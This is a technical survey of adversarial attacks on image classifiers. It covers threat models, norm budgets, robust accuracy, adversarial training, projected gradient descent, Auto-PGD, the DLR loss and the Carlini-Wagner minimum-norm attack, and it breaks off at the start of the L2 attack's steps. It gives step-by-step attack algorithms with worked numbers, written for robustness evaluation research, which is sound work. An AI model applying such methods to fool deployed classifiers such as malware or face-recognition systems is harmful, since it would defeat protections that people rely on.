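# Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers: Gradient-Based, Transfer and Query-Based Methods Compared

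## What is an adversarial example, and what must an attack declare?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. In the best-known case, the change to a photograph is too small for a person to see, but the classifier now labels the photograph an ostrich. Some researchers study adversarial examples because real attackers might use them against spam filters, malware detectors or face recognition. Others use attacks to test classifiers, because a deliberate search may find a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, which random testing will almost never find.

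Methods for finding adversarial examples differ mainly in how much of the classifier the attacker can see. Some need its weights, some need only its outputs, and some work on a different model. Comparing them requires shared terms for the classifier, the size of a change and what counts as success.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a list x of pixel values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has three values per pixel, so x holds 3,072 numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x) for the network's logits, the raw scores it gives the classes. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give each class a probability. The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability.

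Most of the evidence comes from three image collections. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour images of vehicles and animals, also in ten classes. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, and its standard task has 1,000 classes.

During training, the images stay fixed and the algorithm computes the gradient of a loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) with respect to the weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient with about as much computation as a training step.

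Nearly every attack uses cross-entropy or margin loss. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Margin loss is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so the predicted label flips when the margin changes sign. Suppose three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1, and the first is correct. Then p is 0.84, cross-entropy is 0.17 and the margin is 2. If an attack shifts the logits to 2.9, 3.0 and 1.0, cross-entropy rises to 0.81 and the margin falls to −0.1, so the predicted label is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such fixed threshold. With ten classes, the predicted label is certainly right when cross-entropy is below 0.69 and certainly wrong when it is above 2.30, but it can be either in between.

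### The discovery and a disputed explanation

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, lists 2004 work against linear spam filters among the early instances. The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network output a class they chose. For every image and network they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On MNIST, a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left 51% of the digits correctly classified, even though people could hardly read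 them. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data, which is what transfer attacks exploit.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as improbable "pockets" in the input space that random sampling would seldom hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause, that networks behave too much like linear functions. Take a linear score w·x with n inputs, and let m be the average size of a weight. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can raise the score by ε·m·n by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The effect grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε of 8/255, the score shifts by 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel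 and shift it by something like 0.017, about 55 times less. This would explain why random noise does so much less damage than a perturbation chosen by an attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported the idea with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that treats the loss as linear. A logistic regression model separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, but its error rate rose to 99% when the attack could change each pixel by 0.25. Because that model is linear, the result confirms the arithmetic but is only weak evidence about deep networks. The same attack also fooled deep networks, which is better evidence for the idea.

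Later measurements of deep networks give mixed support to the linear account. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a stricter test. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and their slope changes at the borders. The paper found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and that the adversarial direction crossed more borders than a random direction did, which it takes as a refutation of the linear account. The two results can both hold if the slope changes only slightly at each border. The claim that an attack stays inside one linear region appears false, but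 the looser claim that many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the output remains plausible. Vassilev and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that models rely on features of the data that do not match human perception. Linearity is best treated as a hypothesis. Gradient attacks can work even if it is not the full explanation, because they only need the gradient to be a useful guide over a short distance.

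### Norms and budgets

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. Attackers usually measure its size with one of these norms:

- L0 counts how many pixels changed and ignores by how much.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest allowed size of δ in the chosen norm. The altered image must also remain valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

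*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the budget for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2, and for ImageNet at 4/255 in L∞. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps, or 3.1% of the range. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 change of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about three and a half times the L2 budget. An attacker who changes only one value can move it by half its range under the L2 budget, about sixteen times as far as 8/255 permits. Neither budget contains the other, so an attack must declare its norm along with ε.

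Goodfellow and colleagues justified L∞ by pointing out that an 8-bit image cannot record differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to them. That argument does not cover a budget of 8/255, or eight of those steps. The larger budget relies instead on the assumption, which Croce and colleagues state explicitly, that no change within the budget alters the true label.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited model of real threats. A malware writer, for instance, needs the altered program to keep working and does not care how many bytes changed. They defend the norms on the grounds that a classifier that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too. However, resisting bounded changes does not guarantee that a classifier will resist others.

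### What an attack must declare

The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" once a model is in use. This definition doesn't limit the size of the modification, so the limit has to come from the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Anyone reporting an attack on an image classifier therefore has to give the norm and its bound ε, the attacker's goal, what the attacker sees, and how many queries (inputs submitted to the target for an answer) the attacker may make.

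An attack is either untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Targeted results also depend on how the target is chosen. When Carlini and Wagner tested one form of their attack on MNIST, the average L2 change was 1.94 for each image's easiest target class and 6.03 for its hardest. If a paper reported only the second number without explaining how targets were chosen, the same network could look about three times as robust.

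Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, made with little or none, with a range of gray-box attacks in between, such as those where the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. They further divide black-box attacks by what the target returns. The main cases are as follows.

| What the attacker sees | NIST term | Typical method |
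|---|---|---|
| Architecture, weights and any defence | White-box | Follow the gradient of the loss |
| The score or probability of each class, per query | Black-box, score-based | Try changes and keep those that lower the margin |
| Only the predicted label, per query | Black-box, decision-based | Search along the boundary between two labels |
| No answers from the target | Black-box, by transfer | Attack a surrogate model and reuse the result |

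The last row describes the strict form of transfer, which *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls "no-box". But some transfer attackers first query the target to train the surrogate model on its outputs, and they should declare those queries too.

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" can leave unclear what the attacker knows or can access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or hide, including the training algorithm, the training data and any random numbers drawn at test time. It recommends that every threat model grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. Carlini and colleagues go further and assume full knowledge by default. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay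 secure even when the enemy knows how it works. This default also makes the test informative, because a classifier that truly resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists one with less, but a classifier that resists a less informed attacker may still fail against a fully informed one.

An attack must also keep to the threat model that the defender declared. If a defender claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an L∞ change below 0.1 may be worth knowing about, but Carlini and colleagues count it as a break of the defence only if it also meets the L2 limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that success rates from different threat models are not directly comparable, so tables that list them together need caution.

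### Two kinds of search, and robust accuracy

An attacker can set up the search in either of two ways. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for any misclassified input within it, usually by making the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label. A minimum-norm attack takes the misclassification as given and looks for the smallest change that achieves it:

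minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ with C(x + δ) ≠ y

Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem with a target class, while Goodfellow and colleagues used a fixed budget. The minimum-norm answer is more informative. If the nearest adversarial example to an image is at distance 0.7, the classifier fails on that image at every budget of 0.7 or more and withstands every smaller one. A fixed-budget attack gives a yes-or-no answer at one value of ε, which is often enough for a comparison, and it does not have to keep shrinking a change that is already small enough.

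Robust accuracy turns these searches into a score for the whole model. For N test images with correct labels:

robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) × the number of images for which C(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed change, and an attack can try only some of those changes. One δ that causes an error proves that the image fails, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the image is robust. Any attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack breaks 350 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 55%. If a second attack breaks 40 more, the figure drops to 51% for the same model, and a third attack may lower it again but cannot raise it. The first attack's success rate is 350 out of 900, or 39%, if one counts only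 images that the classifier originally got right. Papers differ on this, so they need to state the denominator.

Computing exact robust accuracy is infeasible for models of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that with norm-bounded changes the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Certification methods prove that no adversarial example exists for some of the images, which gives a lower bound, often far below the true value. Benchmarks mostly report the upper bound given by attacks, so they need strong ones. The usual standard is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and so does gradient masking, where the model's gradients mislead the attacker but adversarial examples still exist.

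### Adversarial training

Most of the robust models on which researchers compare attacks were made robust by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated during the training itself. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form and cut one MNIST network's error under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form, which is to choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ. Each training step approximates the inner maximum by running a fixed-budget attack on a batch of images with the weights held fixed, then updates the weights as in ordinary training to classify the attacked images correctly. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried,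 their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy and their CIFAR-10 network 46%. The method takes a lot of computation, since every training step contains an attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. A weak attack approximates the inner maximum poorly, so a network trained against one may learn to resist little besides that attack.

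## How does projected gradient descent attack within a fixed budget?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack with a fixed budget. It starts at or near the original image and takes many small steps, each in a direction that raises the classifier's loss. Whenever a step leaves the region the budget allows, PGD moves the image to the nearest point inside it. PGD extends the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Many later gradient attacks keep PGD's structure but change its step size, loss or starting point.

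### One step along the gradient

The attacker wants to maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget. For a small δ, the loss is close to its linear approximation:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, where g = ∇ₓL(x, y)

The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as possible. Under L∞, each entry δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries do. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), which gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

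x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L∞ lets every pixel move by the full ε at once, so the size of gᵢ affects how much a pixel contributes to the loss but not how far it should move. Under L2, the pixels share one budget, so a large move in one leaves less for the rest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂·ε, and it reaches this value only when δ points along g. The best L2 step is therefore ε·g/‖g‖₂, which moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

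A linear classifier with three pixels a, b and c shows the difference. Suppose the margin is

margin = 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.3

At the point (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), the margin is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the label is correct. An L∞ attacker lowers a and c by ε and raises b by ε. This reduces the margin by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε, the largest reduction possible within the budget. The label flips once ε exceeds 0.6/3.5, or about 0.171. With ε = 0.18, the attacked point is (0.42, 0.58, 0.02) and the margin is −0.03.

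An L2 attacker moves against the gradient (2, −1, 0.5), whose length is √5.25, or about 2.29. The margin reaches zero at (0.371, 0.514, 0.143), which is 0.6/2.29, or about 0.262, from the original input. Most of the change is in a, which has the largest weight and moves by 0.229, more than an L∞ budget of 0.18 allows.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.25, the L∞ step would take c to −0.05, so the attacker would have to stop at 0. The margin would then be −0.25 instead of −0.275.

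### Many short steps

On a linear model, a single step is optimal because the gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes along the way, and a sign that was right at x may be wrong for the same pixel at the edge of the budget. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α·sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because maximising L is the same as minimising −L.

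Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, sets out a typical L∞ version with 20 steps of size ε/4:

1. Draw each entry of a starting perturbation uniformly from −ε to ε, add it to the image and clip the result to valid pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, return it to the nearer end of its permitted range.
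5. Clip every pixel to between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, and an L∞ attack uses an ε of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 103 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 105 and 107 and then stops at 108, because 109 is outside the budget. A pixel with an original value of 250 can rise only to 255. Under an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the normalised gradient and, if the perturbation δ becomes longer than ε, multiplies all of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.

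Only the starting point is random, so runs that begin exactly at x all follow the same path and repeating them adds nothing. Runs from different random points can end at different perturbed images, and the attacker needs only one of them to succeed. An evaluation with 20 restarts therefore counts an image as robust only if all 20 runs fail.

### What 100,000 restarts found

A method that only climbs can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though much higher values exist elsewhere. To test how serious this problem is, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image until the loss stopped rising, using both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final cross-entropy values were tightly clustered, with no outliers.

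For each image, the runs found many separate maxima of about the same height. Two end points were about as far apart as two random points in the permitted region, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients, would find much better maxima than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist the others too. They accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist, but argued that gradient methods would rarely reach them. Their evidence is thorough for each image, but it covers only ten images and a single loss.

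Their results on the adversarially trained MNIST network, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, show that restarts still matter:

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Adding 19 starts to a single-start, 40-step attack lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, while adding 60 steps lowered it by 1.4. Even when the final losses are similar, a small difference can change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary. The step size may explain part of the gain from longer runs. Each step was 0.01, so 40 steps move a pixel by at most 0.4. The permitted range is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near the wrong end cannot reach the other.

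Accuracy had not reached its minimum at 20 starts either. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, tuned PGD and ran it for 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starts on the released version of the MNIST network. Accuracy fell to 88.21%, compared with 89.62% on the public leaderboard for 50 starts of 100 steps.

### When the loss leads to the wrong class

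The weaker part of the conjecture is the step from cross-entropy maxima to all first-order attacks. An attacker needs the network to output a wrong label, and may find an input that does this by following the same network's gradients on a different loss, even when cross-entropy fails.

Gowal and colleagues show how this can happen even in a linear model with one input and three classes. Let class 0 be correct and let δ range from −1 to 1. Suppose the lead of class 1 over class 0 is −1 + 0.8δ, and the lead of class 2 over class 0 is −1 − 1.2δ. Class 1 never overtakes class 0, because its lead is at most −0.2, but class 2 is ahead by 0.2 at δ = −1. PGD on the margin increases the lead of whichever wrong class is currently closer to overtaking class 0. If δ starts above zero, PGD increases class 1's lead until δ = 1 and fails. If δ starts below zero, PGD increases class 2's lead until it overtakes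 class 0. Each random start has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of two starts succeeds 75% of the time.

Their remedy, the MultiTargeted attack, runs PGD separately for each wrong class and maximises that class's logit minus the correct class's logit. In the example, two runs always succeed. Gowal and colleagues proved that for any linear model with C classes and a convex set of allowed changes, C − 1 runs are enough to find the best attack. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee. In a million random three-class linear models, it found 96.16% of the existing adversarial examples with two starts, and 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. A good classifier tends to leave few wrong classes within reach, so the problem is worse on the models researchers most want to test.

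The effect on real networks varied. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, ordinary PGD left 53.70% accuracy and MultiTargeted left 53.07% with the same number of gradient computations. On the MNIST network, ordinary PGD was the slightly stronger attack, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network behaved less linearly around its images, and concluded that using many starting points mattered more there than the choice of target.

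Differences this small can still change how two networks compare. On ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, ordinary PGD made a network with extra denoising layers look more robust than the same network without them, but the two were about equally robust under the MultiTargeted attack.

### A step size that never changes

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. A fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on simple convex problems. Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel has changed by 0.013, and the step is 0.01. Starting from zero, the pixel's change goes to 0.01, then 0.02, then back to 0.01, and keeps alternating between the two. Smaller steps would get closer to the peak but could reach less of the permitted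 region in the same number of iterations.

This kind of cycling is common. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on 12 adversarially robust models with up to 1,000 iterations per image and a step of ε/4. They stopped a run as soon as it returned to a perturbation it had already visited, because a deterministic attack with a fixed step can only repeat itself from then on. Stopping early gave exactly the same robust accuracy and saved about 90% or more of the iterations on eight models, 42% and 46% on two others, and under 2% on the remaining two. The images that PGD broke usually took only two or three steps. A report of "1,000-step PGD" may therefore describe an attack that stopped making progress long before the end.

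Croce and Hein tried seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from two groups. The loss usually levelled off early and below the best value found. Very small steps delayed this but did not produce better results. Gowal and colleagues report that fixed-size sign steps with cross-entropy loss were suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over a year. They preferred Adam, an optimiser that adapts its updates to past gradients, with a step size that shrank during the run.

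### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to choose the step size from the progress of the run. The user sets only the number of iterations. It works as follows:

1. The first step size is η = 2ε, large enough to take a pixel from one end of its L∞ range to the other.
2. At each iteration, Auto-PGD computes an ordinary projected step from the current image x⁽ᵏ⁾ to a candidate z. It uses the gradient's sign for L∞ and the normalised gradient for L2.
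3. It combines that step with the previous move: x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75(z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ). The second part is momentum, which damps sudden changes of direction.
4. It keeps a record of the image with the highest loss so far.
5. At set checkpoints, it halves η if either of two conditions holds. One is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The other is that η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then.
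6. After halving η, it continues from the best image on record.

The 75% rule detects steps that are too large for the local loss surface. The other condition detects runs in which most steps raise the loss slightly, but drops cancel those gains and the best value never improves.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the budget, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If Auto-PGD halves the step at each of the first seven, η falls from 2ε to ε/64. The attack thus explores the whole permitted region early in the run and later refines the best point it has found.

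Auto-PGD's step-size schedule depends on the total budget, so a 1,000-iteration run explores for longer than a 100-iteration run. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss rose more slowly at first in the longer runs but ended higher. Auto-PGD reached a higher cross-entropy than any of the fixed step sizes at every budget from 25 to 1,000 iterations.

### Why cross-entropy fails on a confident model

A better step size is no help if the gradient is zero. Cross-entropy in terms of the logits z is

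CE = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient of the logarithm is the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities p. Grouping the terms for the correct class y gives

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

When p_y is close to 1, the first weight is close to 0. The other probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so they are also close to 0, and the whole gradient shrinks.

An L∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But computers usually run networks in single precision, which cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The earlier example had logits of 4, 2 and 1 and a p_y of 0.84, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying the logits by 10 brings p_y within about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of 1. Single precision rounds it to 1, so the correct class's term in the gradient becomes zero. Multiplying the original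 logits by 100 reduces the second class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero. Every term is then zero, so the gradient has no sign to follow and PGD does not move. All three versions give the same label, so the classifier is no more robust than before.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD found few adversarial examples. Dividing the logits by a larger constant restored the gradients and gave a much lower robust accuracy, even though the division doesn't change the predicted labels.

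In their wider tests, the error on this model was large. The model classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced this accuracy only to 79.67%. With a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the same algorithm reduced it to 41.16%.

### A loss that ignores scale

That loss is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). Write z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits. Then

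DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator in brackets is the margin. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant leaves DLR unchanged because the constant cancels. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves it unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences. For example, DLR is −2/3 for logits 4, 2 and 1 and for logits 400, 200 and 100. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and becomes positive only after the prediction changes. The denominator makes the loss rise when the strongest wrong class gains on the correct one and the third-ranked class falls behind, which steers the attack towards a single wrong class.

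The plain margin also avoids the exponentials that cause cross-entropy to vanish, but it still changes with the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could cause problems. For attacks that target a particular class t, Croce and Hein replace the numerator with z_y − z_t and the denominator with z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. AutoAttack uses this targeted form.

Targeted DLR also provided much stronger evidence against Mądry's conjecture than the small gaps that Gowal and colleagues measured. On a CIFAR-10 model published by Zhang and Xu in 2020, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 71.40% with cross-entropy and to 37.54% with targeted DLR, even though both attacks are first-order. On another model, accuracy was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with targeted DLR.

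Square Attack, which uses only class scores, not gradients, was more effective than Auto-PGD against the MNIST network that supported the conjecture. It reduced the network's accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for Auto-PGD. The conjecture does not cover gradient-free attacks, but Mądry and colleagues expected networks to resist them better than the strongest first-order attacks.

### How much each change helps

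Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The best ordinary version overall was PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4. The figures are mean robust accuracy, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Loss | Best ordinary PGD | Auto-PGD |
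|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

With the same loss, Auto-PGD lowered mean accuracy by 0.84 to 1.94 points. Switching Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 5.47 points, so the loss mattered more than the step size. Results varied widely between models. On individual models, the margin loss left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR, and at most 5 points less.

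On 32 of the 43 models, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss also beat whichever of the six ordinary versions worked best on that model. It did so on 37 models with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. It fell short mostly on models where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these models' gradients are misleading and that such large steps work because they make the search partly random.

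The advantage of Auto-PGD's step-size rule is smaller on more recent robust models. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested 29 highly ranked models from the RobustBench leaderboard on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With cross-entropy and 100 steps, PGD and Auto-PGD differed by at most about 0.4 percentage points in the accuracy they left. Changing the loss sometimes had a larger effect. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD left 74.96% accuracy with cross-entropy and 69.55% with DLR. On several of the ImageNet models, however, DLR left slightly more accuracy than cross-entropy.

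Doldo and colleagues also make the stronger claim that fixed-step PGD often beats Auto-PGD, which is doubtful. They report that a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues has 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and 62.02% under their own PGD. But Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% on that model with Auto-PGD and the same loss. The two Auto-PGD results differ by more than seven points, which suggests that the groups ran the attack differently. Doldo and colleagues' finding about cycles does not depend on this comparison.

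### Improvements since Auto-PGD

Since no loss works best everywhere, an attacker can use several in one run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss during a run lowered mean robust accuracy by 1.05 points compared with using a single loss. Switching between cross-entropy and DLR lowered it by 1.39 points.

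Xie and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2025, obtain a larger gain on ImageNet from a new loss, the probability margin. It is the highest wrong class's probability minus the correct class's probability:

PM = p_max − p_y

The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of two other losses. The first is ordinary cross-entropy, weighted by p_y, which lowers the correct class and spreads the gain over all the wrong ones. The second is a targeted loss, weighted by p_max, which raises only the leading wrong class. As that class gains probability, the attack concentrates on it. On all 29 models, PGD with this loss lowered accuracy further than PGD with cross-entropy, DLR or the margin loss. Compared with the best of those three, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.22 more points on ImageNet and mostly by a few tenths of a point more on the CIFAR datasets.

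The full attack adds a preliminary stage that works on p_max or p_y alone. In each stage, it shrinks the step size smoothly from 2ε towards zero. Robust accuracy under this attack was within 0.4 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack on every model, and the attack took about 3% of the running time. It is therefore a well-tested improvement for adversarially trained models.

The probability margin does not solve the problem of extreme confidence. When p_y rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0, it has a zero gradient, like cross-entropy. An evaluator who suspects very large logits still needs DLR or a rescaling test.

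New attacks of this kind appear often, and their authors usually choose the settings for comparing them with others. *AttackBench* (2024) ran the same tests on more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and over 800 configurations. Only a few outperformed the rest, and faults in the code kept many from finding better solutions or from running at all.

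## How do Carlini-Wagner and other attacks look for the smallest change?

Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, which is a harder search than PGD's. PGD can enforce its budget by moving an image back inside the permitted region, but no simple formula moves an image to the nearest point with a different label. The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the requirement that the label must change into a penalty. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear at each step, and several faster attacks raise and lower a budget until it is just large enough to reach the boundary between two labels.

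### From a constraint to a penalty

With a target class t and the limits on pixel values, the minimum-norm problem becomes

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ with C(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The label jumps from one class to another, so it has no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace the label condition with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs t. The attack then minimises

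distance(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

where c is a positive constant. Szegedy and colleagues had used the same idea with cross-entropy as the penalty. The version of f that worked best for Carlini and Wagner uses the logits:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), 0 )

The term f is the amount by which the target class's logit falls below the highest other logit. Once the target class has the highest logit, f is zero and the attack only has to reduce the distance.

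The linear classifier from the discussion of PGD shows the effect of c. Its margin was 0.6 and its gradient had length 2.29, so a move of length r straight towards the boundary leaves a margin of 0.6 − 2.29r. With squared L2 distance, the attacker minimises r² + c·max(0.6 − 2.29r, 0). If c is 0.1, the minimum is at r = 0.115, where the margin is still 0.34 and the label is still correct, because moving further would increase r² by more than it reduced the penalty. From c = 0.229 upwards, the minimum is at r = 0.262, the smallest change that reaches the boundary.

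A very large c gives the same answer as 0.229 in this linear case, but not in a deep network. With a large c, the first steps follow whatever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of distance. The search can then cross the boundary far from its nearest point and settle there. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes.

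They therefore look for the smallest c that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of what the best possible c gave in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The best c differs greatly between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on MNIST and found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed higher values.

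### The L2 attack

The L2 version of the attack works as follows:

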